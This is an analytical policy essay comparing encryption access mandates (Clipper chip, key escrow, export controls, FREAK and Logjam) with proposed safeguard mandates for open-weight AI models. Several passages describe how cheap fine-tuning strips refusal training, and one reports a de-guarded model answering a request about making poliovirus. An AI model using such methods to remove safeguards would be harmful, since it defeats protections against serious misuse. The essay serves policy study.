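# Lessons from encryption access mandates for required safeguards in open-weight AI models

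## What the two kinds of mandate ask for

An encryption access mandate is a law or official order that requires the maker of a phone, a network or a messaging service to keep a way for investigators to read what its users send or store. Governments have tried to impose such mandates since the 1990s. A safeguard mandate for open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, would require developers to build in protections against serious misuse that still work after someone else has modified the model. This idea is much newer, and lawmakers were still debating bills on it in 2026.

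### Keys and who holds them

Encryption scrambles a message with a mathematical procedure and a secret number, the key. The procedure is usually public, so secrecy depends entirely on the key. Anyone who has the key can unscramble the message at once, while everyone else has to guess it. A key n bits long has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. For a 128-bit key, the number of possible values has 39 digits, which is far too many to try.

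Public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s, lets two people who have never met agree on a key while others listen in. Each device generates a pair of keys, hands out the public key and keeps the private key. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it. Because this is slow, devices normally use the pair only to agree on a session key, a fresh key for a single call or conversation, and scramble everything else with that.

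The location of the keys matters most for policy. An ordinary email provider protects mail on its way to the provider's own computers and unscrambles it there, so the provider can read the mail and hand it over when a court orders it to. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and the recipient's devices hold the keys, and the company passes along text that it cannot read. Signal and WhatsApp work this way, according to *Governments continue losing efforts to gain backdoor access to secure communications* by Forno, a cybersecurity researcher and critic of mandates. When large companies began to turn on end-to-end encryption by default in the 2010s, investigators lost the ability to get stored messages by serving a warrant on the company, according to Monteiro (2026) in *Security Is Not Enough*, a legal study of the disputes over encryption. The company can often still tell them who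 wrote to whom, and when.

Lawful access mandates are meant to restore that lost access or prevent its loss. They have taken three forms: escrowed keys, built-in interception, and scanning on the user's device.

Key escrow means that a third party stores a copy of the user's key, which investigators can request when they have legal authority to read someone's messages. Whoever guards the copies could read everybody's messages. Monteiro describes a design meant to address this risk, in which government agencies each hold one component of a key and must combine the components before anyone can use it. Splitting the key makes abuse by a single official harder, but the stored keys are still a target for theft.

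Built-in interception does not involve the user's encryption keys. A network operator must design its equipment so that it can copy one customer's traffic and deliver the copy to the authorities. This works well for ordinary phone calls, which the operator can already hear. If customers use end-to-end encryption, however, the operator can deliver only scrambled text that the police cannot read. A variant for messaging services avoids this problem with what Forno calls a hidden "ghost" participant. The service secretly adds a member to a conversation, and the sender's phone, which encrypts a copy of each message for every member, also encrypts one for the ghost. The mathematics of the encryption stays the same, but users can no longer be sure who is in the conversation.

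Client-side scanning moves the inspection to the user's phone, where the message is still readable. To detect known images of child abuse, for example, software on the phone computes a short fingerprint of each picture before it is sent, compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images, and reports any match. For pictures or texts that nobody has catalogued, the software would have to estimate how likely they are to be illegal, which leads to more mistakes. The message still travels encrypted, as defenders of the method can point out, but that is little comfort to users who chose encryption so that no outsider would examine their messages. Whoever controls the list also decides what else the phone looks for.

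### Weights, refusals and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that in effect hold everything the model has learned. The program combines the weights with the user's text to compute a reply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input.

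Training produces the weights by repeated small corrections. The developer runs the model on an example, measures the error L (how far the output was from the wanted output), and changes each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is how fast the error grows as that weight grows, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this step across a huge body of text during a full training run. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with input from over 100 experts.

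After this stage, a model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for poison. To train it to refuse, the developer writes or collects examples in which the assistant declines a dangerous request, then applies the same correction rule, with L now small when the model declines. Usually, people or another model then score competing answers, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the same numbers that encode the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so the developer can't harden it separately from the rest of the model, as a manufacturer could harden a lock.

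Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Refusal training is itself fine-tuning, which is why more fine-tuning can undo it so easily. Someone who has the weights swaps the examples, so that L is small when the model complies, and runs the rule again. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recounts experiments in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Those models dated from 2023, but the paper also cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes were still enough.

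Gomes also concludes from the experiments that a restriction on publishing weights would not fix the underlying weakness, because the twenty-cent attack was on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through a service that let customers fine-tune it. Gomes is right about the weakness, but a company that sells fine-tuning can look at the customer's training data, test the resulting model and close the account, while a developer who has published the weights can do none of this.

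Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which this happened to well-meaning users who were adapting a model for another purpose, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. A safeguard that must survive modification therefore has to withstand changes made by ordinary customers as well as attackers.

Refusals are one safeguard among several. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the measures relevant to published models by stage: choosing the training data, training, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring afterwards. In the first stage, the developer can filter dangerous material out of the data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of just getting past a refusal. Filters that check requests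 and answers are added at deployment. They can work well on a company's own servers, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort, data and computing that someone with the weights needs to undo a safeguard. It is a matter of degree, which will make it difficult to write into a statute.

### Why nobody can take a published model back

Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of ways to release a model. It starts with models nobody outside the company can use, followed by models that people reach through an app or an API (a connection by which other software sends requests to the model), and then models that customers can also fine-tune through the company's service. All of these are closed models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. "Open source" properly also requires releasing the training code and data, which most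 publishers of weights keep private.

Licences sometimes forbid harmful uses, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used in Chinese military work although the licence prohibited it.

Developers cannot recall model weights once they have published them. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), which argues against export controls on models, stresses that copying weights costs almost nothing. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people look for models, can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this holds back many casual users. But a determined user can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one. Developers also cannot force anyone to install a fix. If a company discovers a flaw in a closed model, it can fix the model for every user by changing it on its own servers. A flaw in a published model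 stays in every copy that its owner does not update, and an owner who wants to keep the flaw will not update.

Monitoring fails for the same reason. A company that serves a model over the internet can see new accounts, payment details and patterns of requests, and Stout argues that such firms are often best placed to stop abuse. The developer sees none of this when a model runs on the user's own machine. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, and by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them modified from other people's models. Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in the matter, gave the same reasons in July 2026 for thinking that open weights potentially carry a higher risk, but said it did not want them banned.

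These features also have benefits. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers can test it for faults, and developers can adapt it to languages that the large companies neglect. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter from technology companies, defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. Because this definition includes modification, a mandate for lasting safeguards would require a model that users can change in every respect except its safeguards.

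### The common structure and four questions

Both kinds of mandate require a product to keep a property that some of its users want to remove. A phone or messaging app must keep a way for investigators to get in, and a model must keep a refusal or a gap in its knowledge. In both cases the product also reaches the people with the strongest reason to remove that property.

They are not all criminals. Forno mentions journalists and victims of domestic violence among those who depend on messages that nobody else can read. For AI, a 2026 commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, points out that guardrails can stop a model from doing the legitimate work of finding and patching security holes in other people's systems, which requires much the same knowledge as attacking them.

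In 2026, Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* described the dispute over open weights as a repeat of the 1990s fight over escrowed keys. Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, and the digital-rights group EFF compared limits on AI models with the old limits on encryption software. Others dispute the comparison. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights express far less than source code does and that the law may regulate them for what they do. Anthropic rejects the premise that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

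Four questions are worth putting to any such requirement, whichever field it comes from.

Forno considers it nearly impossible to build an encryption backdoor that opens only for approved purposes. But Monteiro surveys active cryptographic research that aims to give governments access without weakening security for everyone else, so the question is still open, at least in theory. Whether developers can build the required safeguards for open-weight models depends on how much tampering the safeguards have to withstand. A laboratory cannot test whether a safeguard "survives modification" until someone specifies how many training examples and how much computing power the attacker gets.

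An access mechanism weakens security by creating a new way in, which thieves and foreign intelligence services will look for too. Monteiro cautions that security is not opponents' only concern. If cryptographers did build a perfectly secure access mechanism, many opponents would still object on grounds of privacy. A safeguard in a model creates no comparable way in. Its burden falls mostly on people like the security workers in the Brookings example, who lose a tool that attackers may still have.

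People can get around a mandate by disabling the required measure or switching to a product that lacks it. Forno expects criminals to switch when governments weaken popular apps, leaving everyone else less secure without any benefit. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that officials would test an AI model with its guardrails in place, while bad actors would use a version without them. In the article's example, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model stripped of its guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and he got an answer.

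Bengio and colleagues observe that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, which suggests that even a weak safeguard would have some effect. But once one capable person has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, everyone else only needs to download it. Whether that copy makes the world more dangerous depends on what researchers call marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate, and that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small risk, can add up to a large one.

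A legislature may pass a mandate, weaken it or drop it, and a company may comply, go to court or withdraw the product from the country. These political outcomes don't always match how well a mandate works technically, so one has to ask who brought them about and why. Exporters can defeat a workable scheme because it would lose them foreign customers, and a law with well-known holes can stay on the books for decades if the police find it useful and the damage doesn't fall on anyone powerful.

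## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a device for private phone calls. It plugged in between the base of an ordinary telephone and its handset, digitized speech and encrypted it with DES, a federal standard since 1977 that used 56-bit keys. At the start of each call, the two callers' devices agreed on a new session key, and each displayed a four-character code computed from it. Callers who read out matching codes knew that nobody had connected another device between theirs to decrypt the call. Matt Blaze, who was then starting out as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that a wiretap on such a call would have been useless with the technology of the time.

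The announcement alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs the US government's own ciphers. The NSA alerted the FBI, where officials argued internally that communications resistant to a warrant were already illegal. According to Monteiro, they prepared a memorandum to AT&T that cited civil and criminal penalties. The government chose the NSA's gentler plan instead. The agency hurriedly designed an encryption chip that gave investigators access to the encrypted communications, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it in place of DES by agreeing to buy a large number of the devices. AT&T recalled the DES models, which soon disappeared from the market.

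On 16 April 1993 the White House presented the chip, called Clipper, as part of a voluntary programme. According to Monteiro, the government planned to make adoption voluntary but inescapable by buying in bulk and offering an NSA cipher better than any competitor's. The Justice Department alone bought about 9,000 of AT&T's new Clipper phones at roughly $1,000 each. Under a presidential directive in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993), the Attorney General was to pay with money from seized assets.

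It was less clear whether the programme would remain voluntary. In questions and answers released with its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), the White House addressed whether it would restrict other encryption if a technical solution failed. It called this "a fundamental policy question" for a later review. The administration was not proposing a ban, but it would not concede that Americans had a right to unbreakable encryption.

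### How investigators would get in

Clipper scrambled calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys. These were 24 bits longer than DES keys, so trying every key would take 2^24, or about 17 million, times as much work. Denning (1994), in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation*, calculated that if the cost of computing halves every year and a half, Skipjack would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years to become as cheap to break as DES was in 1994. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of five outside experts the government allowed to examine the cipher. They found no significant risk that it could be broken by a shortcut, though some critics thought the reviewers were too close to the NSA.

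Keeping the Skipjack cipher secret protected the access scheme. If the NSA had published it, Denning explained, anyone could have built a product that used the government's excellent cipher without the escrow. Nobody knew how to hide a cipher reliably in software, so Skipjack had to be built into a tamper-resistant chip. *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), issued by the federal standards agency NIST, made Clipper a federal standard and names the cipher but does not describe it.

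Each chip had a 32-bit serial number and its own permanent 80-bit key, the unit key U. When the factory programmed the chip, it split U into two components:

U = U1 ⊕ U2

The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If U1 is random, neither component alone reveals anything about U. NIST held one component, and a division of the Treasury Department held the other. Each agency required two people to access its stored components.

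At the start of every encrypted call, the chip produced a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, which engineers called the LEAF:

LEAF = E_F(ID, E_U(K), c)

K is the session key for that call, and E_U(K), which takes up 80 bits, is K encrypted with the unit key. ID is the 32-bit serial number, and c is a 16-bit checksum, a number computed from the other data so that a chip can detect errors or tampering. The chip then encrypted all 128 bits with the family key F, a secret that all Clipper chips shared.

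Investigators with a wiretap order would record the call along with its access field. They would open the field with the family key, read the serial number and send it to the two escrow agents with proof of their legal authority. The agents would return U1 and U2, which the investigators would combine to get the unit key. They would then use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

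The unit key unlocked every call the device made, including those before or after the period the court had authorised. Some critics wanted the escrow agents to release only one session key at a time. Denning replied that a suspect might have hundreds of conversations a day, and that audit records would expose any misuse of the unit key.

All of this depended on the caller sending the access field, so the designers built the receiving chip to decrypt nothing until it received a field that passed its validity check.

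### Sixteen bits

Blaze wondered how well the chips enforced that rule. After a briefing at Bell Laboratories, the NSA invited him to its headquarters and let him take home samples of a newer product, a plug-in computer card for encrypting email and files. The card's chip, Capstone, had Clipper's functions and some others. The NSA asked him to look for interesting applications and agreed to let him publish the results.

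He connected the card to a workstation and sent it access fields to see which it would accept, without opening the chip or attacking the cipher. The card rejected a field left over from an earlier session key and a valid field with any single bit changed. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could verify only the checksum, not whether the encrypted session key inside the field was real.

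A 16-bit checksum has 2^16 = 65,536 possible values. Any random string of 128 bits therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and the sender's own card could test the guesses before sending anything. Each test took about 38 milliseconds, as Blaze (1994) reports in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*:

65,536 × 38 ms = 2,490,368 ms ≈ 42 minutes

That was the average time to find a forgery. The receiver's unmodified chip would accept it and decrypt the message normally, but an investigator who opened the forged field would find a random serial number and a random string in place of the session key. Blaze built a file-encryption program this way, and apart from the wait it worked like the approved version.

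Forty-two minutes is far too long to set up a phone call, and the caller could not do the search in advance because the two devices chose the session key only when the call began. Blaze acknowledged that this limited the attack in telephony, perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. The delay might not matter much for email, fax and stored files, and sixty cards working together would cut it to less than 45 seconds.

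If both parties wanted to evade the government, they did not need to search for a valid access field. The sender could transmit the message without one, and the receiver's software could have its own chip generate a new valid field and then feed it back to that chip. With one common way of chaining blocks of data, this garbled only the first block of the message, so the sender could put a dummy block in front.

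The NSA could have repaired the first weakness. Blaze proposed shortening the encrypted session key in the field by 16 bits and giving the space to the checksum. Investigators would then have to guess the missing 16 bits, which would take a few seconds. At the same rate as before, forging the resulting 32-bit checksum would have taken one card about five years. Blaze was much less hopeful about the second weakness. Chips could refuse fields they had generated themselves, but that would hamper legitimate file storage, and a user with two cards could get around it by generating the field on one and decrypting on the other.

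Blaze attributed this to an unusual requirement. Ordinary cryptography protects two people who both want the protection to work. Clipper also had to protect the interests of an investigator who took no part in the call and could do little once the devices were in users' hands. The sealed chip kept the Skipjack algorithm secret, but users controlled the software around it and could keep the strong encryption while disabling the investigator's access. Writing a program to do this took expertise, but installing one would not, and Blaze expected such patches to spread over the internet as other software did. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight AI model and posts the result is doing much the same, with no sealed chip to work around.

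In June 1994, the New York Times (1994) reported on its front page that the flaw would not let an outsider break a coded conversation, but that it could leave Clipper no more useful to the government than encryption already on sale. NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its basic design objective of providing secure communications that still allowed lawful wiretaps. That was a fair defence for ordinary phone calls, but a weaker one for the computer cards, which the government intended to sell off the shelf.

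### The case for a voluntary chip

Denning became the most prominent defender of Clipper outside the government. For this, hackers she had once defended called her the "Wicked Witch of the East", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says She Can't Crack the Clipper Chip*.

She began with the government's role in setting encryption standards. DES needed a successor, and she argued that if the government endorsed a strong cipher without a means of access, criminals would almost certainly use it, and police would lose wiretaps and seized records as evidence. Investigators of child pornography had already found files they could not open. She also argued that escrow was easier to reverse. If the escrow system failed to protect the keys, the government could destroy them and leave users with strong encryption. She predicted that adding escrow after encryption without it had become widespread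 would be extremely difficult, and that prediction has held up well.

One objection to Clipper was that criminals would not buy a phone that the government had announced it could tap. In *Crime and Crypto on the Information Superhighway*, Denning (1995) granted that criminals might avoid Clipper but thought the market could lead them to use escrowed devices. Companies might want escrow as insurance against losing their own keys, manufacturers might prefer it because it would be easier to export, and government orders would add to demand. Once most people had escrowed devices, criminals might use them too, if only to talk to everyone else.

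This argument is plausible, since plenty of criminals use whatever phone is in the shop, but it required Clipper to become the ordinary product. By October 1995 Denning had acknowledged the difficulty in a letter to *Technology Review*, which LaMacchia (1995) copied to a mailing list. She wrote that the critics had made an important point, that products without escrow would flood the market as long as no law controlled the sale of encryption in the United States. Eighteen months earlier she had denied that Clipper was a first step towards outlawing other encryption. Anyone who wanted to avoid Clipper could do so while it was voluntary, and making it compulsory would have required a ban that the White House had said it was not proposing.

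The Clipper chip met broad opposition. EFF's archive (2003) includes a letter to the president from three dozen leading cryptographers and a March 1994 Time/CNN poll in which 80% opposed the chip. More than 50,000 people signed an online petition by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which warned of damage to privacy and innovation. NIST's request for comments on the proposed standard drew responses from 276 individuals and 22 industry organisations, according to the Federal Register (1994), although EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of those 298.

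Many objected to a secret cipher and to two executive branch agencies holding the keys. Industry objected that foreign customers were unlikely to buy a product that gave the US government, but not their own governments, access to their data. Froomkin's 1996 law article *It Came From Planet Clipper* argued similarly that schemes to preserve wiretaps at home could hurt American sales wherever comparable local products came without such schemes. Clipper also required a special chip just as ordinary software was becoming able to encrypt at almost no extra cost. Denning expected the chip to cost $10 in large quantities, which was cheap for hardware but expensive compared with software encryption.

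Monteiro concludes that these economic objections contributed more to Clipper's failure than Blaze's discovery did, and Blaze agrees that Clipper would probably have failed even with a stronger access field. No one found a flaw that exposed users' conversations to outsiders. Clipper's failure is therefore poor evidence that escrow leads to stolen secrets, because hardly anyone used it long enough to test this.

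In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told Congresswoman Maria Cantwell that the administration would limit the standard to voice calls, which left out computer networks. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip. The Justice Department's purchases were supposed to start a mass market, but none appeared. NIST formally withdrew the standard in October 2015.

### From key escrow to key recovery

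The government tried again with software, partly under pressure from Congress, in a plan opponents called "Clipper II". This addressed the complaint about expensive hardware, but the hardware had been there to stop users from removing the escrow. In August 1995, NIST asked industry how products could resist alterations that would disable the escrow mechanism, and how to test that resistance (NIST 1995). Developers of open-weight models face nearly the same two questions. Cryptographers also kept finding flaws. *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (Frankel and Yung) describes attacks on Clipper and several of the proposed replacements, including a software one.

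Officials also looked for foreign partners, since a worldwide scheme would have removed American exporters' disadvantage. At the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only France and Britain supported the American proposal. Officials also failed to get escrow written into an international agreement on export controls. At home, a 1996 National Research Council report commissioned by Congress found existing policy "not adequate" for an information society, even though critics had feared that the panel had too many members with backgrounds in intelligence and law enforcement.

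By then officials preferred the term "key recovery". Private companies could now hold the keys, or a product could attach each session key to the message in a form that a recovery company could unlock. The government's main leverage was its control over exports, and officials treated firms better if they promised to build recovery into future products.

In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997), eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, argued that the government's requirements caused problems whichever of these designs a company chose. The requirements were access without the user's knowledge, adoption everywhere, coverage of live communications as well as stored files, and keys within two hours of a request at any time of day.

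Their best-known argument is that key recovery creates concentrated targets. A recovery company would be able to read the most valuable communications of all its customers, so a thief or a corrupt employee could do more damage there than by attacking any one customer. Each encrypted message would also have to indicate where to find its key, which would tell thieves where to look. Splitting keys, as Clipper did, reduces the danger but at least doubles the recovery agents' costs, and someone must still put the parts together quickly for the police. Stored keys also put old conversations at risk. Two phones can normally destroy their session key when a call ends, so that nobody can later decrypt a recording of it. Key recovery requires someone to remain able to decrypt it for years.

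Abelson and colleagues argued that the complexity of key recovery could cause failures even if everyone involved were honest. The United States had over 17,000 law enforcement agencies. Within two hours, a recovery centre would have to establish that a request came from one of them, check the court order, identify the right user and period, recover the key, deliver it securely, and log every step. A criminal who stole a police officer's digital signature could use it to forge requests for other people's keys. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that even the NSA, perhaps the most capable cryptographic organisation in the world, had made mistakes with Clipper, a much smaller system.

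They had less evidence about cost. They listed round-the-clock staff, secure buildings, slower product design, government inspectors and the burden on users, and suggested that the total could reach many billions of dollars, but they did not calculate it. They argued more persuasively that phone customers would be paying for a feature that served only the police. A business may want a spare key to its stored files, but it has no use for a spare key to a phone call, because the caller can dial again if the original key fails.

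Supporters of key recovery answered that companies were already building such products. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) agreed in a new preface to *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* that small systems were not hard to build, since a company can put its backup keys in a bank safe. The difficulty was in providing secret, near-immediate access to everybody's communications, and they knew of no proposal that had been properly analysed at that scale. Their study left out the benefits to police, so it can't show on its own that the drawbacks outweighed those benefits. It put the burden of proof on supporters of key recovery, and no one published a substantive technical reply in the first year. Most of the group wrote a successor report in 2015, when the dispute had moved to smartphones.

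The government gave up on key recovery by the end of the 1990s and relaxed its export rules. Wiretaps remained useful to police for at least the next decade. Blaze cites the official count for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and still got the evidence in all six. They had learned to look for the readable text or the keys on a suspect's computer, or at a company that held a copy. Those figures predate the spread of end-to-end encryption by default, so they are weak evidence of how police have managed since.

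Some officials who had wanted access also changed their minds. Mike McConnell testified for Clipper in May 1994 as director of the NSA. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) lists him among the former security chiefs who opposed key escrow in 2015, along with Michael Hayden, another former NSA director, and Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security. It quotes one former NSA chief as saying that the country was "better served by stronger encryption". He also said that the agency had solved the problem of doing without Clipper by other means, including metadata and bulk collection.

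## Export limits on encryption software, 1991 to 2000

The export controls that officials used to promote key recovery were older than Clipper. US law classed encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles, so anyone exporting an encryption product needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. Americans could make, buy and use any encryption within the country.

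Some officials thought the rules covered research too. Monteiro recounts that in 1977 an NSA official wrote to warn an engineers' society that its coming symposium on information theory would violate the arms regulations. The agency said he had written in a personal capacity, and the symposium went ahead. Licensing was manageable while encryption came in machines that governments and banks bought in small numbers. By 1991 it also came as software, which anyone could copy onto a floppy disk.

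### Weak versions for foreigners

In 1992 American software publishers and the government agreed that mass-market programs would get quick export approval if they used one of two named ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits. Banks and a few others could get exceptions, but 40 bits was in practice the limit for ordinary products.

Many companies used 128-bit keys at home, which multiplied the number of possible keys by

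2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88 ≈ 3 × 10^26

A computer that tests a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 128-bit key in about 10^22 years. Computers were much slower in August 1995, but the French researcher Damien Doligez still found the 40-bit key to a test transaction from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

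Netscape shipped two versions of its browser, both with a 128-bit key, but the international version sent 88 of those bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had only 40 to guess. To download the stronger version, customers had to declare that they were in the United States or Canada, and many Americans didn't bother. Under a different arrangement that Lotus reached in 1996, the international edition of its Notes software used 64-bit keys but attached 24 bits of the key to each message in a form that only the NSA could decrypt. This left the NSA with 40 bits to guess and everyone else with 64.

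Maintaining two versions cost money, and some companies sold the weak one everywhere. According to Monteiro, the 1996 National Research Council report concluded that export controls had become an indirect way of restricting encryption inside the United States.

### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. He rushed to release it in June 1991 because a Senate bill urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could obtain readable text. A friend uploaded copies to bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and people outside the United States soon had the program. Later versions used 128-bit keys.

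In 1993 US Customs began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann for exporting PGP, his encryption program, without the licence required for munitions. He had not sent the program abroad himself, so the case would have depended on whether putting a program where foreigners can copy it counts as exporting it. The Justice Department closed the investigation in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason, and no court ever decided the question. By then PGP was in use around the world, and the investigation had given it a good deal of publicity.

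The controls did not cover printed books. The State Department confirmed this in 1994, when the engineer Philip Karn asked about a cryptography textbook that contained source code. He could export the book, but he needed a licence to export a floppy disk containing the same code. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. In 1997 Zimmermann's company exported a new version as more than 6,000 printed pages. Volunteers in Europe, organised from Norway, spent over a thousand hours scanning and correcting the pages, then turned the code into a working program that anyone outside the United States could legally download.

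### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, designed a cipher called Snuffle and asked permission to publish its source code and a paper describing it. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that the State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued. During the case the government moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department's export regulations, but Bernstein still needed a licence.

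The dispute depended on the distinction between source code and object code. Programmers write and read source code, which looks like a mixture of algebra and English. Software translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. In May 1999 two of the three appeals judges in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled for Bernstein. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a later appeals ruling on gun files, explains that the majority relied on cryptographers' use of source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. The majority therefore concluded that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, applied to that code, but expressed no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge considered encryption source code a tool for encrypting messages, even if academics also learned from it.

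The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but it never ruled because the government let Bernstein post his work, which made the dispute moot. The withdrawn opinion is the most famous decision in favour of publishing code. It has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, a broader ruling than the Ninth Circuit's. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which musicians use to communicate even though most people cannot read it.

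Junger's victory was also incomplete. Because source code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, the judges said the export rules had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a restriction is lawful if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens speech no more than necessary. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules passed. Neither Bernstein nor Junger left a binding ruling that the export controls were unconstitutional.

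### Why the government loosened the rules

The White House announced in September 1999 that it would remove most of the limits, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export ordinary retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Anyone could post encryption source code online after sending the government a copy or the web address. Exports to a few countries, such as Iran and Cuba, remained illegal.

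EFF, whose lawyers represented Bernstein, has long given his case much of the credit. The appeals ruling came four months before the announcement and must have worried the government's lawyers, but officials had other reasons to give way. Foreign companies were already selling encryption products that American companies could not export. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. American software and internet companies lobbied hard, and more than 250 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. Vice President Gore, who had handled the Clipper policy, was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

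The government also had no workable compromise left. From late 1996 it had let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery. In July 1998 a machine that EFF had built for less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. After that, officials could hardly present 56-bit encryption as adequate protection for online shopping. Along with the new export policy, the White House proposed $80 million for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encrypted evidence, which suggests that it expected the police to investigate without control over encryption products.

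### FREAK and Logjam

Netscape's engineers had built the weak export ciphers into the protocol that protects web connections so that a foreign browser and an American server could agree on a cipher both supported. Almost nobody needed the export ciphers after 2000, but many administrators left them on because disabling them might cut off customers with old browsers and keeping them seemed harmless.

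In March 2015, researchers from Microsoft, the French research institute INRIA and elsewhere published an attack called FREAK. The attacker had to control some point between the user and the website, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot. When the browser asked the server for strong encryption, the attacker changed the request to ask for the export version. The server replied with a 512-bit public key. Several browsers, including Apple's Safari, had a bug that made them accept this key even though they had not asked for it. The browser then used the key to encrypt the secret from which both sides would compute their session key.

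An attacker can break a public key of this kind by finding the two prime numbers whose product forms part of it, which is much easier than trying every possible key. A 512-bit public key therefore offers much less protection than a 512-bit session key. By 2015, finding the primes took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could do the work once and then read or alter many people's connections.

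More than a third of websites with valid certificates still accepted the export keys when the researchers announced the FREAK attack. One was nsa.gov, which the researchers used to demonstrate the attack.

The Logjam attack followed in May 2015. Like FREAK, it made servers use export-grade encryption, but it exploited a flaw in the protocol, so browsers without FREAK's bug could still be vulnerable. It broke a different method of agreeing on keys, in which both sides compute with a large shared prime number. After a week of preparation for one 512-bit prime, the researchers could break individual connections using that prime in about a minute. That preparation worked against 82% of the vulnerable servers, because they all used the same prime. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

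Software makers removed the export ciphers or fixed the bugs, and neither attack has a known victim. The two attacks are still better evidence of harm to security than anything in the Clipper affair. The government had wanted foreigners to have weak encryption, but fifteen years after it abandoned the policy, someone on the same café network as an American could have used the leftover export ciphers to read that person's connection to a bank.

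### Whether model weights are speech

Bernstein and Junger won protection for source code, which people write and read. Model weights are different because a reader could learn little from them, even in print. A model with 400 billion weights, printed at a thousand numbers a page, would fill 400 million pages.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues from this that publishing weights is generally not speech. A programmer can follow a few lines of source code that define a small model, but even an expert cannot tell what its weights mean without running the model or analysing it by computer. Weights mainly serve as instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein grants that weights are in a sense compressed data about the training text, and that the law may protect scientific data, but he thinks people distribute weights mostly so that they can be run.

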